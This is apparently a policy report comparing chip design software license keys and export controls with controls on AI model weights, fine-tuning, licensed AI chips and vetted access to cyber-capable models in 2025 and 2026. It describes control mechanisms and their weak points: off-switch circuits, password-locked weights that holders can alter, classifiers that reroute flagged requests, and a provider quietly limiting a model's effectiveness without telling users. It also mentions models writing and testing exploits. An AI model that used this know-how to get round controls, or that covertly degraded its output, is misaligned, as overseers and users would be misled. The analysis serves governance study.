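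Kleinhans argued in 2022 that restrictions encourage Chinese companies to develop their own tools. The 2025 cut-off gave them more reason to do so. Even a civilian customer that had broken no rules learned that it could lose its suppliers' support overnight because of an unrelated dispute, and restoring access in July could not remove that worry. A cautious customer might keep the American software but also start paying a Chinese vendor.

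The American companies and Siemens still held 80 to 90 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, according to the digest of the Caixin article. Huawei and several Chinese software firms had developed tools for 14 nm and older processes by March 2023. Ethan Qi of the market research firm Counterpoint told Caixin that EDA software is technically easier to develop than other chipmaking tools, but that vendors need to work closely with chip designers to make it competitive. If he is right about the need for close work with designers, the loss of American support could help Chinese vendors by giving them customers willing to test unfinished products.

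The results of Empyrean, the largest Chinese vendor, provide some evidence. Its revenue rose 19.3 percent in the first nine months of 2026, to 960 million yuan, or about $143 million. Growth accelerated to 29.8 percent in the third quarter. But *华大九天(301269)：26Q3业绩明显加速* (浦 and 陈, 2026), by two analysts at the Chinese broker Orient Securities, shows that software sales rose only 4.9 percent in the first half of the year, while technical services rose 53.9 percent. A rush by Chinese companies to replace their American tools should have shown up mainly in software sales.

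The comparison is imperfect because the first half of 2025 included more than five weeks of the cut-off, and a burst of purchases then would make growth a year later look weak. 浦 and 陈 also infer from Empyrean's higher profit margin that software sales may have recovered in the third quarter, since software costs almost nothing to reproduce and services need staff. They recommend the company's shares, which may incline them to a favorable reading, but the inference is reasonable.

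Empyrean's net profit for the nine months almost tripled to 27 million yuan, but without one-off items it lost 31 million yuan, a larger loss than a year earlier. Third-quarter profit also benefited from 67 million yuan of other income, a category that consists mainly of tax refunds and subsidies for EDA projects. The company is spending heavily to catch up, with research costs of 630 million yuan, or about 66 percent of revenue, according to *华大九天(301269)：Q3营收增长提速*, a note by 苏 and 刘 (2026) from another broker, Zhongtai Securities.

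Empyrean remains small beside its foreign competitors. Cadence's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.63 billion, almost 28 times Empyrean's. If Cadence spent the typical industry share of 35 percent on research, it would have spent about six times as much in those three months as Empyrean did in nine. 苏 and 刘 expect Empyrean's 2026 revenue to reach 1.58 billion yuan (about $235 million), roughly a quarter of what Synopsys alone earned in China in fiscal 2024. Cadence was growing about as fast as Empyrean, although its growth came from customers around the world.

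Empyrean was strongest in tools for analog chips, while processors are mostly digital. To fill gaps in its range, it has invested in two other Chinese companies. One makes software for placing and wiring digital circuits, and the other makes software for late changes to a design. Empyrean has also introduced an AI platform based on Chinese open models, with an assistant for each of its tools.

AI could help newcomers compete, but the established vendors are using it too. On September 30, 2026, Synopsys announced an agreement with OpenAI to develop a specialized model for chip design. Its chief product officer, Ravi Subramanian, then said the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to make similar tools for the Chinese market, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), a Chinese account of a Nikkei Asia report. More than a year after the cut-off, Synopsys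 evidently still considered China worth developing products for. Its presence there gives Chinese customers less reason to accept weaker domestic tools.

Reinsch and Junusova, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, found a slow decline in the American share of the market for design tools in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. They nevertheless considered shortages of skilled workers and poor enforcement of export controls more serious threats to US economic security than Chinese substitutes. The chip design industry's trade association, whose members lose sales to export controls, helped pay for the work and might have welcomed a stronger warning about Chinese competitors. Writing for the same think tank, Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that chip controls in general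 can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

The 2026 figures therefore support a modest version of the argument about substitutes. Chinese vendors are growing, and the cut-off gave customers a good reason to try them, but Empyrean's software sales show no sudden shift as a result. Sanctions on particular companies, government subsidies and the general growth of Chinese chip design also add to demand for domestic tools. A longer ban might have had a much larger effect, because customers would have had to find another tool or stop work once their keys expired.

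### Changes since July 2025

The rule on keys still appears to be in place, unchanged. On the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website, section 734.19 still has the heading that the December 2024 rule gave it, which names software keys alongside access information. BIS has since focused its main new chip controls on other parts of the supply chain.

The latest rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It restricts overseas data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also makes it harder for some chip designers to get advanced chips manufactured, by narrowing how a factory can show that a chip falls outside the controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists four main changes,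 and none concerns design software or its keys. A designer with a valid key and a finished design can therefore still be unable to get the chip made.

Another rule could affect many more renewals. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed organizations to affiliates at least half owned by them, then suspended the change that November for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected this delay to the trade truce. China made a matching concession by suspending its own export restrictions on 16 American organizations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

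If the affiliates rule returns, vendors will need to know who owns each Chinese customer, as well as the customer's name. An affiliate could keep using its current keys, but under section 734.19 the vendor would need a government license before issuing new ones.

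## Controls on model weights and fine-tuning, 2023 to 2026

Model weights, unlike license keys, normally have no expiration date, so anyone with a copy can keep running it indefinitely. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but copies spread over the internet within about a week, and Meta could not disable them by refusing to renew a key.

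Developers and governments have since tried to control model weights before anyone receives them, or to control the chips that run them. Fine-tuning needs separate controls.

### Who controls a copy

A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, install them on a customer's isolated servers under a contract, or keep them and let customers use the model over the internet. The table compares these arrangements with chip design software that requires a license key.

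| Arrangement | Who can copy it | Who can update it | Who can observe its use | Who can end its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software with a key | The customer, but a copy needs a valid key | The vendor, while it provides support | The customer, and the vendor if the software can send reports | The vendor, when the key expires |
| Published weights | Anyone | Anyone, for their own copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |
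| Weights on a customer's isolated servers | The customer, unless encryption prevents it | The provider, if the customer installs the update | The customer | The customer, or the provider if it built in an expiration date |
| Weights kept by the provider | The provider | The provider | The provider | The provider, at any time |

Published weights are like a design tool without a license check. The developer can attach terms that forbid certain uses, but to enforce them it would have to find the offender and go to court. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 possible controls, notes that nobody can recall or patch published weights, and that users can remove or forge the record of where a model came from. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. By contrast, when Synopsys strengthened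 its license keys in 2018, it could expect most customers to return for a new key.

A provider that keeps the weights has much more control than a chip design software vendor. It can see requests as they arrive, change the model or close an account within a day, and reserve some abilities for vetted users. But its customers have to send it their data. Governments and banks may be as unwilling to do that as chip companies with unreleased designs, which gives AI developers a commercial reason to install closed models on customers' premises.

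### Gemini on isolated servers

Google sells its closed Gemini models this way. Shirodkar (2025), who heads Google Distributed Cloud, the company's system that runs in customers' own buildings, announced the plan in April 2025. Customers could buy the necessary Nvidia machines from Google or another supplier. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described the product as the first proprietary frontier model for use on customers' premises. Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer their latest models in this form at the time.

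The version of Gemini for isolated servers became generally available on August 27, 2025, while a version for connected servers was still in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI among the early customers.

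Google has more control over a connected installation than an isolated one. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes the connected version as hardware that Google manages at the customer's site and links to its own cloud. The isolated version has no connection to Google or the public internet and operates entirely inside the customer's security perimeter.

For connected installations, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes two ways of protecting the weights while the model is running. Confidential virtual machines keep data encrypted in the computer's memory, and remote attestation lets a distant computer check what software a machine is running before trusting it. A provider can combine the two by releasing the key that decrypts the weights only to a machine that passes the check. This resembles a license key tied to a host identifier,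 but it checks the machine's software as well as its identity.

A provider cannot repeat that check from outside once the machine is isolated. It can stop supplying new models and support, or sue a customer that breaks the contract, but a shutdown signal would not reach the machine. A vendor of chip design software has the same problem when a customer works offline, and the model provider could use the same solution by putting an expiration date in the software that runs the model. The date would protect the provider only as long as the customer could not extract the weights and run them with other software.

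The choice of customer therefore matters a lot. A Singaporean agency that wants next year's Gemini has good reason to honor its contract. The provider also has to know who is behind an order, and Cadence's compliance staff failed for five years to establish this for the Chinese military university. The hardware may help identify the customer, since somebody has to deliver and maintain the machines. But Cadence employees visited the university's campus, and the sales continued.

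### The 2025 control on closed weights

The first US measures aimed at powerful models mostly required companies to collect and report information. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a certain size. It also required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

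On January 13, 2025, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced export controls on certain closed model weights and extended controls on AI chips (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025). The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the rule created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

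Exporters of these weights generally needed a government license. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries were exempt unless they were exporting to a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad. According to another firm, Faegre Drinker, it covered some weights produced outside the United States and included a warning to American cloud companies that local subsidiaries of foreign firms might train a model and send the weights to their parent.

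#### Why published weights were exempt

The rule did not cover published weights. American export controls generally exempt published information, and a license requirement would have achieved little for a file that anyone could already download. BIS also exempted closed models that had used less computing power than the most advanced published model. The threshold could therefore rise "based on published open-weight models", as the law firm ArentFox Schiff puts it in *The Parting Blow*.

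In simplified form, the rule controlled closed weights only if:

training operations > 10<sup>26</sup>, and training operations ≥ those of the most advanced published model

Suppose a company trains a closed model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It needs to consider the control as long as the most advanced published model used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If a competitor publishes one that used 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the control no longer applies to the first company's weights. A company unsure whether the control applies could classify its own model using BIS guidance, rely on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute or the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide.

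This exemption was sensible, since a ban on weaker closed models would mostly have hurt their sellers. But it let any developer in the world loosen the American control by publishing a large enough model. The number of training operations is also an unreliable measure of what a model can do. Ansari points out that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so an efficiently trained closed model could be more capable than the best published one and still fall outside the control.

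The control also had to work differently from the rule on license keys. Under section 734.19, BIS can stop a chip design vendor from renewing a key years after the customer installed the software. Ordinary weights need no renewal after delivery, so BIS had to decide before they left the country who could be trusted with them indefinitely.

#### A rule that nobody enforces

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

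A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce told GAO that it had only begun rescinding the rule, which would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until that process ended. GAO knew of no further steps, so the control on weights was still legally in effect but unenforced as of May 12, 2026.

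The office also decided that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. The decision gives Congress a chance to vote the promise down, but does not restore enforcement. The law firm Pillsbury says companies have to weigh the risks and decide for themselves how to comply. An exporter that ignores the rule is relying on a policy that a later administration could reverse.

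Ten days after the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the weights control, BIS sent Cadence the letter that cut off chip design software for China. That letter gave BIS leverage over customers who already had the software, whereas a ban on exporting weights would not have affected copies already delivered.

### AI chips that run on a license

Even if model weights cannot be made to expire, it may be possible to put time limits on the chips that run them. Several researchers have proposed AI chips that stop or slow down unless they regularly receive a new license, which is called offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licenses as temporary passwords, each of which unlocks a set amount of computing. These proposals are the closest technical equivalent to the license keys used for chip design software.

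Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software built into a device. A regulator would issue each license as a small file, which might look like this:

```
chip           7C41E0
license        12
clock cycles   1,000,000,000,000,000
signature      B83D5A...
```

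The chip ID does the work of a host identifier. The regulator produces the signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and the chip checks it with a matching public key stored in its firmware. The rest of the process is as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it looks for an unused license in its memory.
2. It checks that the license is for this chip, that its number is higher than that of any license used before, and that the signature is genuine.
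3. It records the license as used and adds the permitted clock cycles to its allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops and looks for another license.

A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, the license above would last a little under eight days of continuous use. Turning off the chip would waste any remaining allowance.

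The regulator would not need a connection to the chip. The owner of an isolated data center could send the regulator a list of chip IDs, by e-mail if necessary, and carry the licenses back into the data center. To cut off an owner, the regulator would stop issuing licenses. Refusing to renew a chip design key works the same way but takes effect much more slowly, because a design key may have years left, while a license of this kind could run out in days.

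#### Building the lock into the silicon

A firmware lock may not withstand someone with time, equipment and physical possession of the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each new chip. Each circuit controls an essential function, such as addition or data routing, which stops working when the circuit's own allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of these circuits without damaging the functions they control.

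The circuit sends a random number, and the authority returns a license that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse the license. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie chose a lock that closes by default because an "off" signal might never reach a chip that is offline in an unknown location. Vendors of chip design software rely on expiration dates for much the same reason.

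The circuits would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most 400 million, or about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023.

#### Development time and cost

Developing and introducing the system would cost far more than the extra silicon. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware prototype would take about three months and a more robust version would take six months. He thought the firmware could be ready for use within a year, and stronger hardware in two to four years. The firmware estimate depended on security features that Nvidia's public documents suggested the H100 already had.

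Two years later, Ansari still rated hardware off-switches as needing research and development. He cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common. Another group he cites called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". But parts of the idea already exist in commercial products. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay extra to unlock, and RAND, a research organization, compared this to a proposed license that would cut an AI chip to 1 percent of its speed when the license expired.

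Chips already in use are a bigger obstacle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. One hardware security expert interviewed for that report said it is "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. A firmware update avoids the cost of replacement, but the owner has to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition for keeping a warranty or for easier approval of future chip exports. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) also favored starting with firmware on exported chips and strengthening the protection in stages.

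Petrie thinks manufacturers might cooperate if licensed chips let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise rule out. That would be a strong incentive, closely parallel to the one in chip design software, where vendors tolerate controls that help them make sales. The incentive would disappear if the government banned the licensed chips anyway.

#### Who would hold the signing key

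Whoever can sign licenses can stop every chip that depends on them. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, treats the holder of the signing key as the real authority in such a system. It suggests that the holder could be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives. Petrie would let manufacturers distribute licenses but not make the licensing decisions, because they have a conflict of interest. Cadence's dealings with the military university support his caution, since the people who sent out the keys also profited from the sales.

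Petrie also considers requiring several regulators to sign each license. This would make it harder for one government to shut down another country's chips, but a disagreement among the regulators could leave everyone without licenses. The signing keys would need secure backups, because losing them all would disable the chips permanently. A mistake at a chip design vendor can stop a customer's engineering work, whereas a mistake in licensing the chips themselves could stop every service that runs on them, including those unrelated to dangerous AI.

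The license also would not control what a chip is used for, because Petrie's firmware counts cycles without distinguishing one kind of work from another. The firmware could deny computing to a particular owner, but a licensed owner could still run any weights and fine-tune them for any purpose. A design tool's key likewise controls who can use the tool but not what they design with it.

### Nvidia's and China's objections

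In August 2025, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in off-switch creates a single weak point that hackers and hostile governments will try to exploit. He compared the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. He cited as a precedent the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read protected communications. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and its existence undermined users' trust.

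The comparison fits a switch that someone can trigger secretly at any time better than an openly documented license that expires on schedule. But the signing key would be the kind of single weak point Reber describes, and splitting it among several parties reduces the danger without removing it. Nvidia also had sales to protect, since foreign customers have good reason to avoid a chip that another government can turn off.

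China was already raising that concern. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator claimed to have information about a backdoor and demanded documents, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied there was one. The accusation shows that suspicion of a remote switch can cause trouble for a seller, whether or not the regulator believed it.

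Ansari thinks remote disablement is technically achievable with more research but politically speculative, because many countries would not accept foreign control of their computers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting access to published models, likewise identifies adoption as the main obstacle to controls built into chips. It proposes subsidized trials in public services such as national health systems, where the benefits would be most visible. A subsidy might persuade a country that could not otherwise afford the chips, but it is unlikely to persuade one that regards the United States as an adversary.

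### What Congress is considering

American lawmakers have concentrated on finding chips. A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require manufacturers to help identify smuggled chips and, as introduced, left room for stronger measures such as remote kill switches, according to a report reposted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

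In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. The draft allowed for inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, so some ways of complying would need no new technology.

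Nvidia has since moved closer to the lawmakers' position. On November 30, 2026, it said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each chip is. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips and that its records feed BIS audits. In 2025, Reber had distinguished optional software under the user's control from built-in switches. Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for these customers, but it reports on chips without turning them off.

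On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law yet.

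According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. This resembles phone-home reporting rather than a license key. Tracking could reveal that a cloud company's chips had moved to China, but someone would still have to recover them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Chip design vendors have found that acting on a report of misuse through the courts can take a long time, even though American judges could sometimes reach the companies they pursued.

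### Locks inside the model

Researchers have also tried to build the lock into the weights. In one design, the developer trains a model to show a certain ability only when a request contains a secret password, and to perform poorly without it. The password resembles a license key, but no separate program checks it. The weights contain both the lock and the ability, and anyone who holds the weights can change them. The password also does not expire, and a user who learns it can share it.

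Other designs aim to make harmful fine-tuning slow or ineffective. A developer can leave dangerous technical material out of the original training data, so that the model has less hidden knowledge for someone to recover. It can also train the model to resist tampering by simulating attempts to change it. Leaving material out spares the developer from having to keep a secret, but it may make the model less useful to legitimate researchers in the same field. These protections can make misuse harder, but so far none has reliably held up against a determined person who holds the weights.

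A developer therefore still has to decide whether to publish the weights, even if they contain a lock. The lock could still be worthwhile if it deters people with little money or skill, just as an ordinary license check stops an office from casually copying a program. On a customer's isolated servers, where a contract and encryption already restrict access, it would add another layer of protection.

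### Fine-tuning with and without the provider

Vendors of chip design software hardly have to worry about customers changing what their product does, because nobody can turn a timing tool into something else by giving it a few thousand examples. Customers can change an AI model this way by fine-tuning it. The provider's control over fine-tuning depends on where it takes place.

Suppose the small design firm wants a hosted model to write test programs in its own style. Hosted fine-tuning generally follows these steps:

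1. The firm asks for access through its account. The provider decides who may fine-tune and which models they may change, and can exclude its most powerful ones.
2. The firm uploads a file of sample requests and good answers. The provider can scan the file and reject prohibited material.
3. The provider trains the model on its own servers. It may save the result as a small set of extra weights that it loads alongside the original model.
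4. Before the firm gets access, the provider can test whether the tuned model still refuses the requests that the original would refuse.
5. The firm uses the tuned model through the provider's service. The provider can monitor it, switch off that version alone or close the firm's account.

The firm never receives the tuned weights, so the provider can withdraw them without the firm's cooperation. If a check misses a problem in the training file, the provider may still notice it during testing or use. The firm also depends on the provider to keep the original model available, because the extra weights are useless without it. If the provider retires that model, the firm has to tune a newer one.

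A firm that downloads a model's weights can choose its own training examples, train the model on its own or rented chips, and use the result without telling anyone. The original developer cannot inspect the data or withdraw the tuned model. If the firm publishes its version, others can build on that too. This freedom is also a major reason to publish weights, since a hospital or chip designer can adapt a model without sending confidential data to the developer.

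Fine-tuning takes little computing, which makes it harder for outsiders to control. According to Ansari, it typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used for the original training. For a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 1 percent is 10<sup>24</sup>. A thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second could do that much in about 12 days, and many jobs need far less. The researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari quotes, consider fine-tuning so widespread that regulators could not practically track it. A rule that applies only to large training runs would cover almost no fine-tuning.

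An isolated installation falls between the two. The provider can prohibit fine-tuning in the contract or leave out the software needed for it. If it allows fine-tuning, it cannot see the training examples or test the resulting model unless the customer agrees to share them. A provider worried about misuse would have to decide before delivery whether to allow fine-tuning, as with access to the weights in general.

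### Whether old weights lose their value

Chip design tools lose value without the vendor's support because they must be updated to match the factory's process design kits. Model weights do not need such updates, so a model that wrote good programs when it was downloaded will write equally good ones three years later on the same hardware. Its knowledge of recent events becomes outdated, but the holder can add documents to a request or fine-tune the model on newer material. Other people may also maintain the surrounding software, especially for a popular published model. A customer with a closed model on isolated servers depends more on the provider for software and perhaps for help with the machines.

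Old weights lose value as newer models appear. A company whose competitors use a much better model may gain little from one that is two years old, so a commercial customer has a reason to stay on good terms with its provider. This gives the provider some of the leverage that a design software vendor gets from updates, but less of it, because the customer can keep using the old model while it looks for a better one elsewhere, including among published models.

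The comparison with newer models matters less to a government that wants to deny a dangerous ability. A model that can already help someone cause serious harm does not become harmless when a better one is released. Defenders may fix the particular weaknesses it can exploit, but that protection comes from their work, not from the lack of vendor support.

An AI ability also becomes easier to reproduce over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents an economic model from RAND in which the cost of acquiring an ability falls after a developer first demonstrates it, because hardware and algorithms improve. More people then find the ability worth the price, so a control can weaken even if the government never changes the policy. Export controls and restrictions on cloud computing delay this by raising the cost, but the number of people the government has to watch still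 grows.

A group denied an AI model may only need to wait until a similar one is cheap to train or free to download, whereas a chip company cut off from design software gets into a worse position over time. The framework is a simplified model and does not predict how long the wait would be for any particular ability.

Sytsma recommends using the time to build defenses and to control the other things a person needs to cause harm with an AI ability. Those things may stay scarce after the models have spread. In chip design, the factory is an obvious example, because it can refuse to manufacture a design even when the designer has working software and a valid key.

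## Vetted access to restricted model capabilities in 2026

A provider that keeps its model weights private can give different customers access to different capabilities. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic limited some of their models' hacking capabilities to people and organizations they had vetted. A request to find security flaws in a program may come from the person who maintains it or from someone planning to attack it, so a provider that looks only at the request has to help some attackers or turn away many defenders.

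### From February to June

The first program began on February 5, when OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced that security workers who verified their identity would get fewer refusals from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI still forbade them to steal data, deploy malware or test systems without permission, and used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity.

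Anthropic started with a much smaller group, announcing on April 7 that more than 40 organizations would get Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Eleven of them, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, took part in Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software before attackers had similar models. In tests, Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote working exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system, on the first attempt 83.1 percent of the time.

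A week later, OpenAI began expanding its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, making it much broader than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that the company had fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests and to analyze programs without their source code. At first, OpenAI gave this model, the most permissive in the program, only to a limited group of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers.

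OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber on May 7, for defenders of critical infrastructure. It explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. Vetted customers therefore got a model that would do more of what they asked but had little additional skill.

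On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its existing Mythos customers. A government order soon interrupted access to both models, but they were available again by July 1 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model but differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to flag requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5 customers. It planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards,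 but not the cyber ones, for a separate group of researchers.

Suppose the small design firm asks Fable 5 to write a test program for a new chip, and Fable does. The firm then asks it to attack one of the firm's own servers to learn whether an intruder could reach its designs. A classifier flags the request, and Opus 4.8 takes over. The firm owns the server and has a good reason to test it, but the request doesn't prove either.

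Chip design vendors use license keys to sell software feature by feature. Anthropic similarly runs one model for everybody and unlocks some of its abilities for selected customers.

Access under a license key depends on which customer, or at least which customer's server, makes the request, regardless of what chip the engineer is designing. If the key is valid and a seat is free, the license server always grants the request. A classifier assesses the content of the request, so it can make mistakes that a license server cannot, and it may block permitted work even for a vetted Mythos user.

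Vetting users may work better than filtering requests in some fields. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that filters work badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a newly designed molecule will do. They propose a system modeled on banks' checks of their customers, in which research institutions would vouch for scientists. A scientist's employer and credentials are weak evidence of their intentions, so the proposal also includes monitoring.

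Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that users could not see. *10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes the announcement that Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on certain AI development work without switching models or telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. A chip engineer knows when a license server has refused a seat, but if a timing tool secretly gave worse results instead, the engineer might send a faulty chip to the factory.

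### Writing an exploit and running it

Most of the classifiers' restrictions apply to the model's answers, but a model that can use tools may also act on live systems. OpenAI showed the difference in May with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites:

- The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote one, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run it against a live internet address.
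- GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the live test and verified its program on a test machine.

OpenAI still blocked some activities at every level, including stealing passwords and attacking other people's systems.

A provider can stop its model from writing the next command, but the command may run on the customer's computer, where the provider does not control the network. Anthropic therefore requires customers in its more permissive tiers to control outgoing network traffic and use devices that their organization manages. OpenAI's newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, accepts API requests only from approved IP addresses. FLEXlm license keys could carry a similar restriction.

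Neither kind of network control proves that a customer has permission to attack a particular target. Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI restricts customers to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Both companies rely heavily on the customer's word. OpenAI acknowledged in May that broader access would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether they had permission.

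A provider can also let customers benefit from a model without letting them instruct it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on August 21 that Mythos 5 would power Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code. The customer gets a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. A person must approve each fix. A chip design vendor could similarly run a timing check for a customer and send back only the report.

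### What the programs check in December 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. They are again one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable's cyber requests now usually go to Opus 4.8 and its biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Security workers apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

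| Tier | Permitted work | Applicants | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Individuals and organizations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on the organization's own systems, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
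| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can offer a recognized accreditation or public credit for a flaw it recently discovered. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. CSCC, the Chinese military university's cover name at Cadence, had no public record and would have struggled to provide such evidence. Phytium, which passed Cadence's checks, might have had less difficulty.

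The small design firm could probably get Defense Access and use it to confirm that a reported flaw in its server is real. Writing new exploits requires Red Team Access. If the firm has no testing team, it has to hire a testing company, which needs its own place in the program and separate approval to work for clients. The design firm then receives the testing company's report and does not use the model itself.

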